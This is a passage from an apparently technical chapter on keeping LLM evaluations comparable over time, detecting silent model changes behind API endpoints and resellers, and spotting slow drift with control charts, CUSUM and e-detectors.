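| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Progress looked faster because the estimated horizons of the weakest models fell and those of the strongest rose. The estimated time for horizons to double, counted from 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which means the two tests measure slightly different things.

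METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but most of the overall change came from the tasks and from chance.

Overlapping runs roughly double the amount of testing during the changeover, and a single METR evaluation already takes one to two weeks. They also require access to the old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It cannot convert the other scores with a single factor, because the table shows that some scores rose and others fell.

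### Regrading stored answers

If the company replaces its grader, it can have the new one score the old answers. A year of weekly tests with 1,000 questions each produces 52,000 answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong grader, so regrading them all would cost about $80, far less than using human graders.

A smaller check can show whether this is necessary. Zhang and Yang describe version $v$ of a grader as

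$$s_v(x) = g_v\!\left(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\right)$$

where $z(x)$ holds the grader's assessments of answer $x$ on several criteria, $w_v$ gives the weight of each criterion, $b_v$ sets the overall severity and $g_v$ turns the result into a score. What the company should do depends on which part has changed:

- If only $b_v$ changes, all scores shift but the order of the answers stays the same, so the company can convert old scores to the new scale.
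- If $w_v$ changes, some answers swap places. No conversion can restore the order, and the company has to regrade.
- If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, almost every answer gets the same score and the company should not use the new grader.

Zhang and Yang propose telling these cases apart with about 200 calls on a sample of known quality. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rule gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of graders. The sample has to resemble the real work, because Mistral-Small 3.2 failed on research proposals but could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

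A grader accessed through an API can also change without notice. Li's method keeps 200 answers with human scores and has the current grader rescore one of them after every five live answers. The stored answers and human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores suggests that the grader has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 stored answers and one rescoring per 20 live answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

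The method assumes that the human scores are still correct. After a change like the 14-day refund rule, a grader that correctly applies the new rule will appear to have drifted.

### Rerunning an archived model

The last remedy is to use an open-weight model as a control. The company downloads the model, keeps the files and puts it through the same test every time. If the assistant's failure rate rises from 2% to 3% and the archived model's rises from 5% to 6%, the likely cause is the test, the grader or the settings. If both models do worse after the test set is refreshed, the new questions are probably harder, since the archived model cannot have trained on questions written after its release.

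The company has to pay for hardware and preserve the software that runs the control model, because an upgrade could change its answers. Renting the model from a host is easier, but the host can change how it runs. The control also adds noise. If both models' scores vary equally, subtracting the control's change from the assistant's doubles the variance, so the company needs twice as many questions for the same precision, and both models have to answer all of them.

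A change in the test may also affect the control and the assistant differently. METR's new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so an old, weak control would have given the wrong correction for a strong model. A control close to the assistant in ability is safer, but the company will have to replace it as the assistant improves and allow another period of overlap each time.

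## Detecting that the model behind an endpoint has changed

Rerunning an evaluation shows how well a system performs, but it requires a grader and often thousands of questions. It takes less work to check whether the model behind an endpoint still behaves as it did before. The tester can do this without grading the answers, by testing whether those from two dates come from the same probability distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

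$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the endpoint gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on the first date, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the same probability on the second. The starting assumption is that $P = Q$ for every prompt in the test.

Suppose the support company asks a model to pick a number from 1 to 10, 50 times in March and 50 times in April. The model picks the number 7 in 30 of the March answers and 18 of the April answers. To see whether chance could explain the gap of 12, the company can use a permutation test. It randomly splits the 100 answers into two groups of 50, records the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. About 3% of the splits give a gap of 12 or more, so the p-value is about 0.03. The company reports a change if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance. That level is also the false-alarm rate. At the usual level of 5%, an hourly test would give about 440 false alarms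 a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

### Model equality testing

Most answers are much longer than one number. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two 50-token answers to the same prompt are rarely identical, and a test that counted exact matches might find none. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers position by position instead:

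1. Collect answers to about 25 prompts, ten per prompt on average, from the endpoint and from a reference. The reference can be the same endpoint at an earlier date, or a published model that the tester runs.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Average this count over pairs within the reference set ($\bar{k}_{PP}$), pairs within the new set ($\bar{k}_{QQ}$) and pairs with one answer from each ($\bar{k}_{PQ}$), and calculate

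$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times to get a p-value.

If answers within each set agree at 20 positions on average and answers from different sets agree at 17, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is $20 + 20 - 2 \times 17 = 6$. The MMD should be close to zero if the model has not changed.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Watermarking slightly biases a model's choice of words so that the provider can recognise its text. The test also detected a small amount of further training more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

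In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the work before publication. The audit compared endpoints only with the published weights, so it does not show that any endpoint had changed over time.

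### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints return the logarithms of the model's highest token probabilities along with its answer, which greatly reduces the sampling needed to detect a change. If the probability of a token falls from 60% to 55%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 1,500 answers from each date to detect the fall with 80% power. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, the tester can see the fall directly, as a change from −0.51 to −0.60.

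The log probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, because of the rounding differences described in the last chapter, so the tester cannot simply check whether they are equal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat them as samples:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities that the endpoint returns, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. Do this $N$ times on each date.
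2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability on each date and calculate the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens seen:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

4. Shuffle the $2N$ responses between the two dates many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

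A prompt as uninformative as "x" works because most changes to a model alter many of its weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text. Longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues checked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found that only 23% returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

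Suppose the model gives its two leading tokens the scores $z_1$ and $z_2$. At temperature $T$, it picks the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}}$$

With tied scores, each token comes up half the time. If an update raises $z_1$ by 0.01, $p$ rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and the tester would need over 600,000 answers from each date to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough to detect it.

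For two tokens, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,g^2}{T^2}$$

where $g$ is the change in the gap between the scores. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ falls. If one token is ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and the ratio goes to zero. At low temperature, a prompt with a clear favourite is therefore useless for detecting small changes.

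Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and rounding differences between runs make near-ties behave like ties. An operator who made every calculation repeatable, as Thinking Machines did, would probably remove many border inputs.

The method has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts identify a 50:50 prompt 75% of the time.
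2. Send each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send five of these prompts three times each and compare the frequencies.

The simplest rule is to report a change whenever a token appears on one date but not the other. With three samples per prompt, this rule gives too many false alarms. An unchanged 50:50 prompt gives the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4, so at least one of five prompts would do so in 76% of checks. The experiments instead average the difference in frequencies over the prompts and apply a threshold to the average.

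### Comparisons on TinyChange

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are trained for a further 1 to 512 steps, while others have some of their weights deleted or random noise added to their weights. The table gives the main results from both papers. Accuracy is the probability that a test of an altered model gives a higher statistic than a test of the unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

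| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models (2025) | Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Five models (2025) | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Five models (2025) | Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Nine models (2026) | Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Nine models (2026) | Model equality testing at temperature zero | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
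| Nine models (2026) | Model equality testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

Scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the second used more models, a wider range of changes and different sampling settings. The two methods cost about the same per request, but the $0.14 covers one request an hour and the $2.20 covers 15. At one request an hour, collecting the ten responses in a full sample takes ten hours.

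Log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper, but it is uncertain whether it is more accurate than the algebra questions, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944) overlap widely. It was much better at detecting very small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions could do so only when about one in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when about half were. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of training whose first step changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary training did.

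The team that built the TinyChange benchmark also developed the two methods that did best on it. Every variant in the benchmark changes the model's weights and affects every request, so the scores do not measure how well a method detects a new system prompt or a fault on a few servers.

### Changes on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable because the weights are public.

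This rule is far less sensitive than the laboratory rule. An $S$ of 1.0 means the listed tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less probable. The rule would normally miss a single training step, so the count probably leaves out many small changes.

None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate for all providers, we would expect about six there, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3% if changes were independent. This is good evidence that OpenAI's endpoints had fewer large changes, but it does not mean that nothing changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analysed 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind an answer. Over two months, each of the six model names it followed, including dated snapshots, led to more than one configuration. The two findings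 are compatible if most of the configurations give nearly the same first-token probabilities. Constant switching between configurations also raises an endpoint's normal variation, which makes the 12-standard-deviation rule harder to trigger.

The border-input study checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes on eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog for 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes, on endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, may reflect a similar replacement.

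Eight changes in that time are about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The endpoints, dates and rules all differed, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more common. The border-input rule also counted a change only if the answers stayed on one side of the threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more, so it would not have counted a fault that lasted two days.

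### Auditing resellers

Many customers buy access to models through relays, resellers that pass requests on to various providers. A relay can save money by quietly supplying a cheaper model than the customer paid for. *KBF* (2026) argues that comparing a relay with its own past works poorly because relays often change suppliers and settings. A relay that supplied the cheaper model from the start would also pass this test.

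In October 2026 Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published a test that compares a relay with the model's official endpoint. The auditor asks each of five questions 50 times. Every question has a short list of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colours. A chi-squared test compares the frequencies with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official endpoint, and the five p-values are combined as

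$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right]$$

One very small p-value makes this average small, so a single revealing question is enough to detect a change. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 give a combined p-value of about 0.005.

The experiments covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and all 240 ways of substituting one for another. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. This accuracy is an average over 15 dishonest relays and one honest one, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%, compared with the intended 5%.

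Some relays supply the right model for most requests and a substitute for the rest. If the substitute answers a share $\pi$ of requests, the answer frequencies become a mixture, $(1-\pi)\,\theta_0 + \pi\,\theta_s$, where $\theta_0$ is the right model's frequencies and $\theta_s$ is the substitute's. Miao and colleagues estimate $\pi$ by finding the mixture that best fits the answers. In simulations with an even split, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. They have not yet tested the method on live relays.

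### The meaning of an alarm

An alarm means that the answers now come from a different distribution, but the cause may be harmless. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares 800 short responses every few hours with a stored baseline. In December 2025 the system reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, although the model was the same. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

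The size of the difference is a poor guide to its effect on quality. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on a set of programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between them. Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but had similar accuracy, because both nearly always failed in different ways. Accuracy can also rise after a change, and none of these tests would distinguish an improvement from a decline.

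A model can also fail an audit because its instructions have changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered only the system prompt or settings. DeepSeek Flash then passed at most 1% of audits under moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69% under minor changes. An auditor who took a failed audit as proof that a relay had substituted a model could therefore be wrong. This sensitivity is useful to the support company, which wants to know about a new system prompt as well as a new model.

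Most of the field detections have no independent confirmation. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Only one of the eight changes in the border-input study directly matched a changelog entry. Unless providers have to disclose changes, outsiders can rarely find out how many alarms were false, and they are even less likely to learn which real changes the tests missed.

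Some endpoints vary so much that a detected change means little. In November 2025, nearly every check by Leshin and colleagues reported a change in DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint, while their checks found none in the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. A DeepInfra customer would have learned that the service was inconsistent, but not on which day an important change happened.

An alarm should prompt a proper evaluation. The support company could run a cheap test every hour and send its full set of questions only when the test detects a change. It would still need stored answers from before the change to compare with the new ones.

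### Changes that a short prompt misses

A test based on the first token of a reply to "x" covers a very small part of what a model does. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability that the model stops, without affecting the first token. Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare, because most changes to a model alter weights that also affect the first token. That seems right for new weights, but a fault in handling long or resumed conversations, such as fault (c) in the support assistant, could leave the first token of the reply to "x" unchanged.

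Testers can choose prompts closer to their own work. Model equality testing works with any prompts and compares whole answers, up to the length the tester pays for. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each available tool. For a company whose assistant looks up orders, tool choice matters more than the first word of a reply.

Faults on a small share of servers are harder to catch. If a share $\pi$ of requests reaches a changed server, the MMD is $\pi^2$ times what it would be if every request did, and the number of answers needed grows roughly as $1/\pi^2$. At the 16% peak of Anthropic's misrouting, a tester would need about 40 times as many answers as for a full change. At 0.8%, the tester would need about 16,000 times as many. Log-probability tracking has the same weakness when it averages a day's responses. If changed servers shifted the log probabilities by 2 on average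 and handled 0.8% of requests, the daily mean would typically move by 0.016, far below the alarm threshold of 1.0.

Looking at each response separately is much more effective if the wrong servers give clearly different log probabilities. If 0.8% of requests reach a wrong server and the router assigns each request independently, sending one request an hour for 30 days gives a 99.7% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. The company would then look for occasional responses outside the usual range, even if the daily average has not moved.

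Comparing each day only with the day before also hides gradual change. Leshin and colleagues keep the same baseline until they detect a change, and they add up the evidence from successive checks. In their experiments, the method detected most changes at the first check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Access and evasion

Providers can restrict the requests and outputs that these tests depend on. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens that Chauvin and colleagues sent to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, although its own API still accepted such requests. Requesting 16 tokens instead of one would raise the yearly cost only from $0.14 to about $1.70 at the prices in the TinyChange comparison. If providers stopped returning log probabilities, this kind of monitoring would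 no longer be possible.

The border-input method works without log probabilities, but it requires access to the start of the model's output. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, two hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the answer, so the method could not be used on them. The search found border inputs on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, and on 78% with 2,000 prompts and extra spending on models that reason before answering. It included only endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, so the figures may not hold for the most expensive models.

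A provider that wanted to hide a change could easily spot a lone "x" sent every hour and answer it from the old model or from stored responses. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, adjusting the new system to match the old one's answers on the prompts the provider expects testers to use. Chauvin and colleagues reply that such tricks might create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The risk to reputation may deter a large provider more than an anonymous relay. The company can make evasion harder by keeping its test prompts private and writing them to look like ordinary customer questions, but longer prompts and answers cost more.

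## Detecting slow drift in a series of results

Fault (b) raises the support assistant's failure rate by 0.1 percentage points a week. Suppose the company looks for it by grading 500 randomly chosen answers every day. At a failure rate of 2%, it expects 10 failures a day, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 3.1$. The fault adds 0.5 to the expected number of failures per day each week.

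### Comparing each result with the last one

The expected number of failures rises by only 0.07 per day. The difference between two days' counts has a standard deviation of 4.4, about 60 times as large, so nobody could detect the rise by comparing one day with the next.

Comparing weekly totals is not much better. The company expects 70 failures a week, fault (b) raises the total by another 3.5 each week, and the difference between two neighbouring weeks has a standard deviation of 11.7. If the company investigates whenever a week has at least 27 more failures than the week before, it gets a false alarm about once every 80 weeks. During the fault, the chance of an alarm is only about 2.5% a week. That chance stays the same as the fault gets worse, because the weekly increase is constant (assuming that the company adjusts the threshold as the counts become noisier). An alarm takes about 40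 weeks on average, and by then the assistant fails on 6% of requests.

A moving baseline has the same weakness. If the company compares each day with the average of the previous 28 days, the baseline rises along with the failure rate. The gap between them settles at about one failure a day and stays there even after the failure rate has doubled. To detect slow drift, the company needs a fixed baseline and a rule that adds up evidence over time.

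### Three control charts

Factories have used such rules for decades in control charts, which plot each new result against limits set from a period when the process was working normally.

The simplest control chart is the Shewhart chart, which gives an alarm when a single result is more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. Bourazas explains in *SPC slides 7* that it uses only the current observation and so discards the information in recent history. This is adequate for detecting large, abrupt changes. Engineers can add rules, such as an alarm after seven results in a row above the mean, but these make false alarms much more common.

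The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) blends each new result $x_t$ with the previous average:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, today's result counts for 20% of the average, yesterday's for 16% and the day before's for 12.8%. The alarm limit is

$$\mu + L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the baseline mean and standard deviation, and $L$ sets how cautious the chart is. (The limit is tighter for the first few results.) For the support assistant, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$ give a limit of 13.1 failures a day. With $\lambda = 1$ the EWMA is a Shewhart chart, and with a small $\lambda$ it behaves much like a cumulative sum.

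The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the results exceed an allowance $k$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The company starts at $S_0 = 0$ and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It usually sets the allowance $k$ halfway between the baseline mean and the mean it wants to detect quickly. In normal operation most results are below $k$, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the mean is above $k$, the total tends to climb. CUSUM is well established in industry, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) sets out procedures for measurements and counts.

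The university notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* give an example with 16 measurements, a baseline mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest value is 2.6, so a Shewhart chart gives no alarm. But four of the last five values are at least 0.7 above the baseline, and both the EWMA and the CUSUM cross their limits at the sixteenth measurement.

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length (ARL), the average number of results until the first alarm. The ARL should be long when nothing has changed, because any alarm is then false, and short after a change, when it is the average detection delay. The table gives ARLs from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* for charts that detect changes in either direction in normally distributed data.

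| Lasting shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | EWMA ($\lambda = 0.2$) | CUSUM ($k = 0.5$, $h = 5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often run the two together.

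### The cumulative sum applied to fault (b)

For the support assistant, we use $k = 11.5$ and $h = 16$. The allowance $k$ is halfway between 10 and 13 failures a day, and 13 a day is a failure rate of 2.6%.

First ignore the noise and suppose that each day's count equals its expected value, $10 + t/14$ on day $t$. The total stays at zero until day 21, when the expected count reaches 11.5. It then grows by 1/14, 2/14, 3/14 and so on, and after $m$ more days it is

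$$S = \frac{m(m+1)}{28}$$

This passes 16 when $m = 21$, so the alarm comes on day 42, at the end of the sixth week.

The alarm usually comes earlier, because a few bad days can trigger it before the trend alone would. A standard approximation, which treats the total as a continuous random walk, gives an average of about 31 days to the alarm and about an 85% chance of an alarm by the end of the sixth week. By day 31, customers have received about 6,900 more failed answers than they would have at the old rate. A Shewhart-style rule that raises an alarm only on a day with 21 or more failures takes about 52 days on average, by which time there have been about 19,000 additional failures.

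False alarms come about once every 560 days on average. The textbook figure of 465 days counts alarms in both directions, so it is not directly comparable. A chart that detects only increases has about half as many false alarms, but failure counts are skewed, with more very high days than a bell curve would have, and this adds some false alarms. At this rate, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is nearly 50%.

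The company can reduce that chance by raising $h$, but detection then takes longer. The next table gives approximate delays for a sudden and lasting rise from 2% to 3%.

| Threshold $h$ | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a sudden rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 3.4 days |
| 16 | 560 days | 5.1 days |
| 22 | 8.5 years | 6.8 days |

Each increase of 6 in the threshold makes false alarms more than five times rarer but delays detection by less than two days. The added delay is longer for slow drift, which takes more time to add the same amount to the total.

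These figures assume the company knows the baseline exactly. If it estimates the baseline from 30 days of grading, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, so a true rate of 2.1% could easily look like 2%. A false alarm would then come about every 170 days instead of every 560. If the true rate was 1.9%, false alarms would be years apart, but under fault (b) the expected count would take an extra week to reach $k$. A longer reference period reduces both problems if the system was stable throughout.

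An alarm also gives a rough date for the change, the day on which the total last left zero, but for slow drift this date is too late. In the calculation without noise, the total leaves zero on day 22, three weeks after the fault began, so an engineer who examined only the updates made since day 22 would miss the cause.

After a repair, the company can restart the total at $h/2$ instead of zero. If the repair has failed, the next alarm comes sooner. For the textbook's CUSUM, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 results to 6.4, but shortens the time between false alarms only from 465 results to 430.

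### The cost of repeated looks

Many teams use an ordinary significance test at each review instead of a control chart. If the company runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%$$

The same problem arises when the company adds each new batch of results to the old ones and tests them all again. Successive tests share most of their data, so the false-alarm rate grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated yes-or-no results whose true rate never changed. They computed an ordinary 90% lower confidence bound at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, but the share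 of series in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. With twelve planned tests, each could use a level of about 0.42%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. If the number of tests has no limit, the levels must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, for example in proportion to $1/i^2$ for test $i$. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this works but loses statistical power, because it treats overlapping tests as if they shared no data. Their alternative gave a tighter bound at every sample size they considered.

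### Confidence sequences and e-detectors

That alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. For a lower bound $L_t$ on the failure rate $p$, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{there is any } t \text{ at which } L_t > p) \le \delta$$

The company can therefore look after every answer, and stop or continue as it likes, without raising the false-alarm rate above $\delta$.

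The idea behind such guarantees is easiest to understand as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the assistant fails more than 2% of the time. After each failure the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5, and after each good answer by 0.97/0.98, a loss of about 1%. If the true failure rate is 2%, the average factor is

$$0.02 \times 1.5 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.97}{0.98} = 1$$

so the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches $20 to 1 in 20. If the company uses $20 as its alarm, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. To get a confidence sequence, the company plays a separate game against every possible failure rate and rules out a rate once the gambler who bets against it has reached $20.

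The bet works well if the failure rate has already risen when the betting starts. At a failure rate of 3%, the money roughly triples for every 500 graded answers and typically reaches $20 in about three days. But at 2%, it shrinks by more than half on a typical day. After 100 days at 2%, almost nothing is left, and the gambler would need about three months at 3% to win back the losses.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new gambler every day and adding up all their money. If $B_t$ is the factor by which day $t$ multiplies each gambler's money, the total is

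$$M_t = B_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1)$$

While the failure rate is 2% or less, the expected total grows by at most $1 a day, the new gambler's stake, so an alarm set at $560 has an ARL of at least 560 days. The alarm takes between five and six days to detect a sudden rise to 3%, about as long as the CUSUM above.

The two methods are closely related. When $x_t$ of 500 answers are failures, the logarithm of $B_t$ is $0.416\,(x_t - 12.3)$, which has the form of a CUSUM step with an allowance of 12.3. Shin and colleagues note that when the distributions before and after the change are both known, a CUSUM built from this kind of ratio has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same ARL.

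The e-detector's guarantee requires fewer assumptions. The company doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution or simulate past data to set the threshold. The failure rate may even vary from day to day, as long as its expected value, given everything that happened before, never exceeds 2%. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose winning and losing margins vary too much between seasons for a simple model. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was −1 or lower. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, their e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

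However, the threshold is often higher than necessary, which delays detection. The delay is longer still if a company wants to limit the chance of *ever* having a false alarm, instead of controlling the average time between false alarms. It then has to give later gamblers smaller stakes, so detection takes longer the longer the system has been healthy before the change.

### Experiments with deployed models

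Podkopaev and Ramdas apply confidence sequences to the error rate of a deployed model. They calculate an upper bound on the error rate from graded examples collected before launch, and a lower bound on the average error rate since launch. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. It ignores harmless changes in the inputs and makes no assumption about how performance drifts. But it requires independent results, a measure of error with a fixed maximum, and correct answers for at least some live requests, though these may arrive late.

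They tested it on image classifiers. One network, trained on clean handwritten digits, then received distorted ones in batches of 50. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down, which people would hardly notice, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points. To simulate drift, they changed the mix of two classes after every 200 examples, and the method consistently detected the harmful increase in the error rate.

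This method has two drawbacks for the support company. First, its upper bound on the baseline is high. With 20 failures in 1,000 graded answers, even an exact 95% bound is 2.9%, and Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound, gives 5.9%. Second, the method tracks the average failure rate since launch, which lags behind the current rate. Suppose the company tolerates a rise of half a percentage point. If fault (b) begins at launch, the average reaches 2.5% after ten weeks, when the current rate is 3%. If the fault begins after a year at the baseline rate, the average takes 28 weeks to reach 2.5%, and the assistant is then failing on 4.8% of requests. No statistical bound could correctly raise an alarm about the average sooner. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, similar to the e-detector, that starts a new test at every time point.

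Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They monitored a small Qwen language model that answered exam-style questions, with one graded answer at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raised the alarm at about step 530. Zhang and colleagues' method raised it at about step 500 by also using another model's guesses at the correct answers to 15 ungraded questions per step. Both methods were allowed a false-alarm probability as high as 25%, and a stricter limit would have made the delays longer.

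*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks each new error among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, a new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If large errors become more common, a gambler who bets on high ranks makes money. WATCH also gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the current inputs, so that mild input drift doesn't set off the alarm. A second bet, based only on the inputs, helps find the cause. If both bets succeed, the cause is probably input drift too large for the weighting to correct. If only the first succeeds, it is probably concept drift.

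On three tabular datasets, including medical spending and bicycle hire, WATCH detected a harmful change after 116 to 190 examples on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test needed 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The gap was much smaller between the versions that control the ARL, where WATCH needed 102 to 156 examples and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 111 to 193, with practically no difference on the bicycle data. Most of WATCH's advantage in the first comparison therefore seems to come from how the methods handle a long healthy period before the change.

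Part of the gain may also come from the data, because WATCH used the size of each error, whereas the rival method recorded only whether the true value lay outside a predicted range. The support company grades answers only as acceptable or not, so it has no error sizes to rank and would probably gain less from WATCH. WATCH can also give an alarm when errors become smaller, because a rank-based test responds to any change in the pattern of errors.

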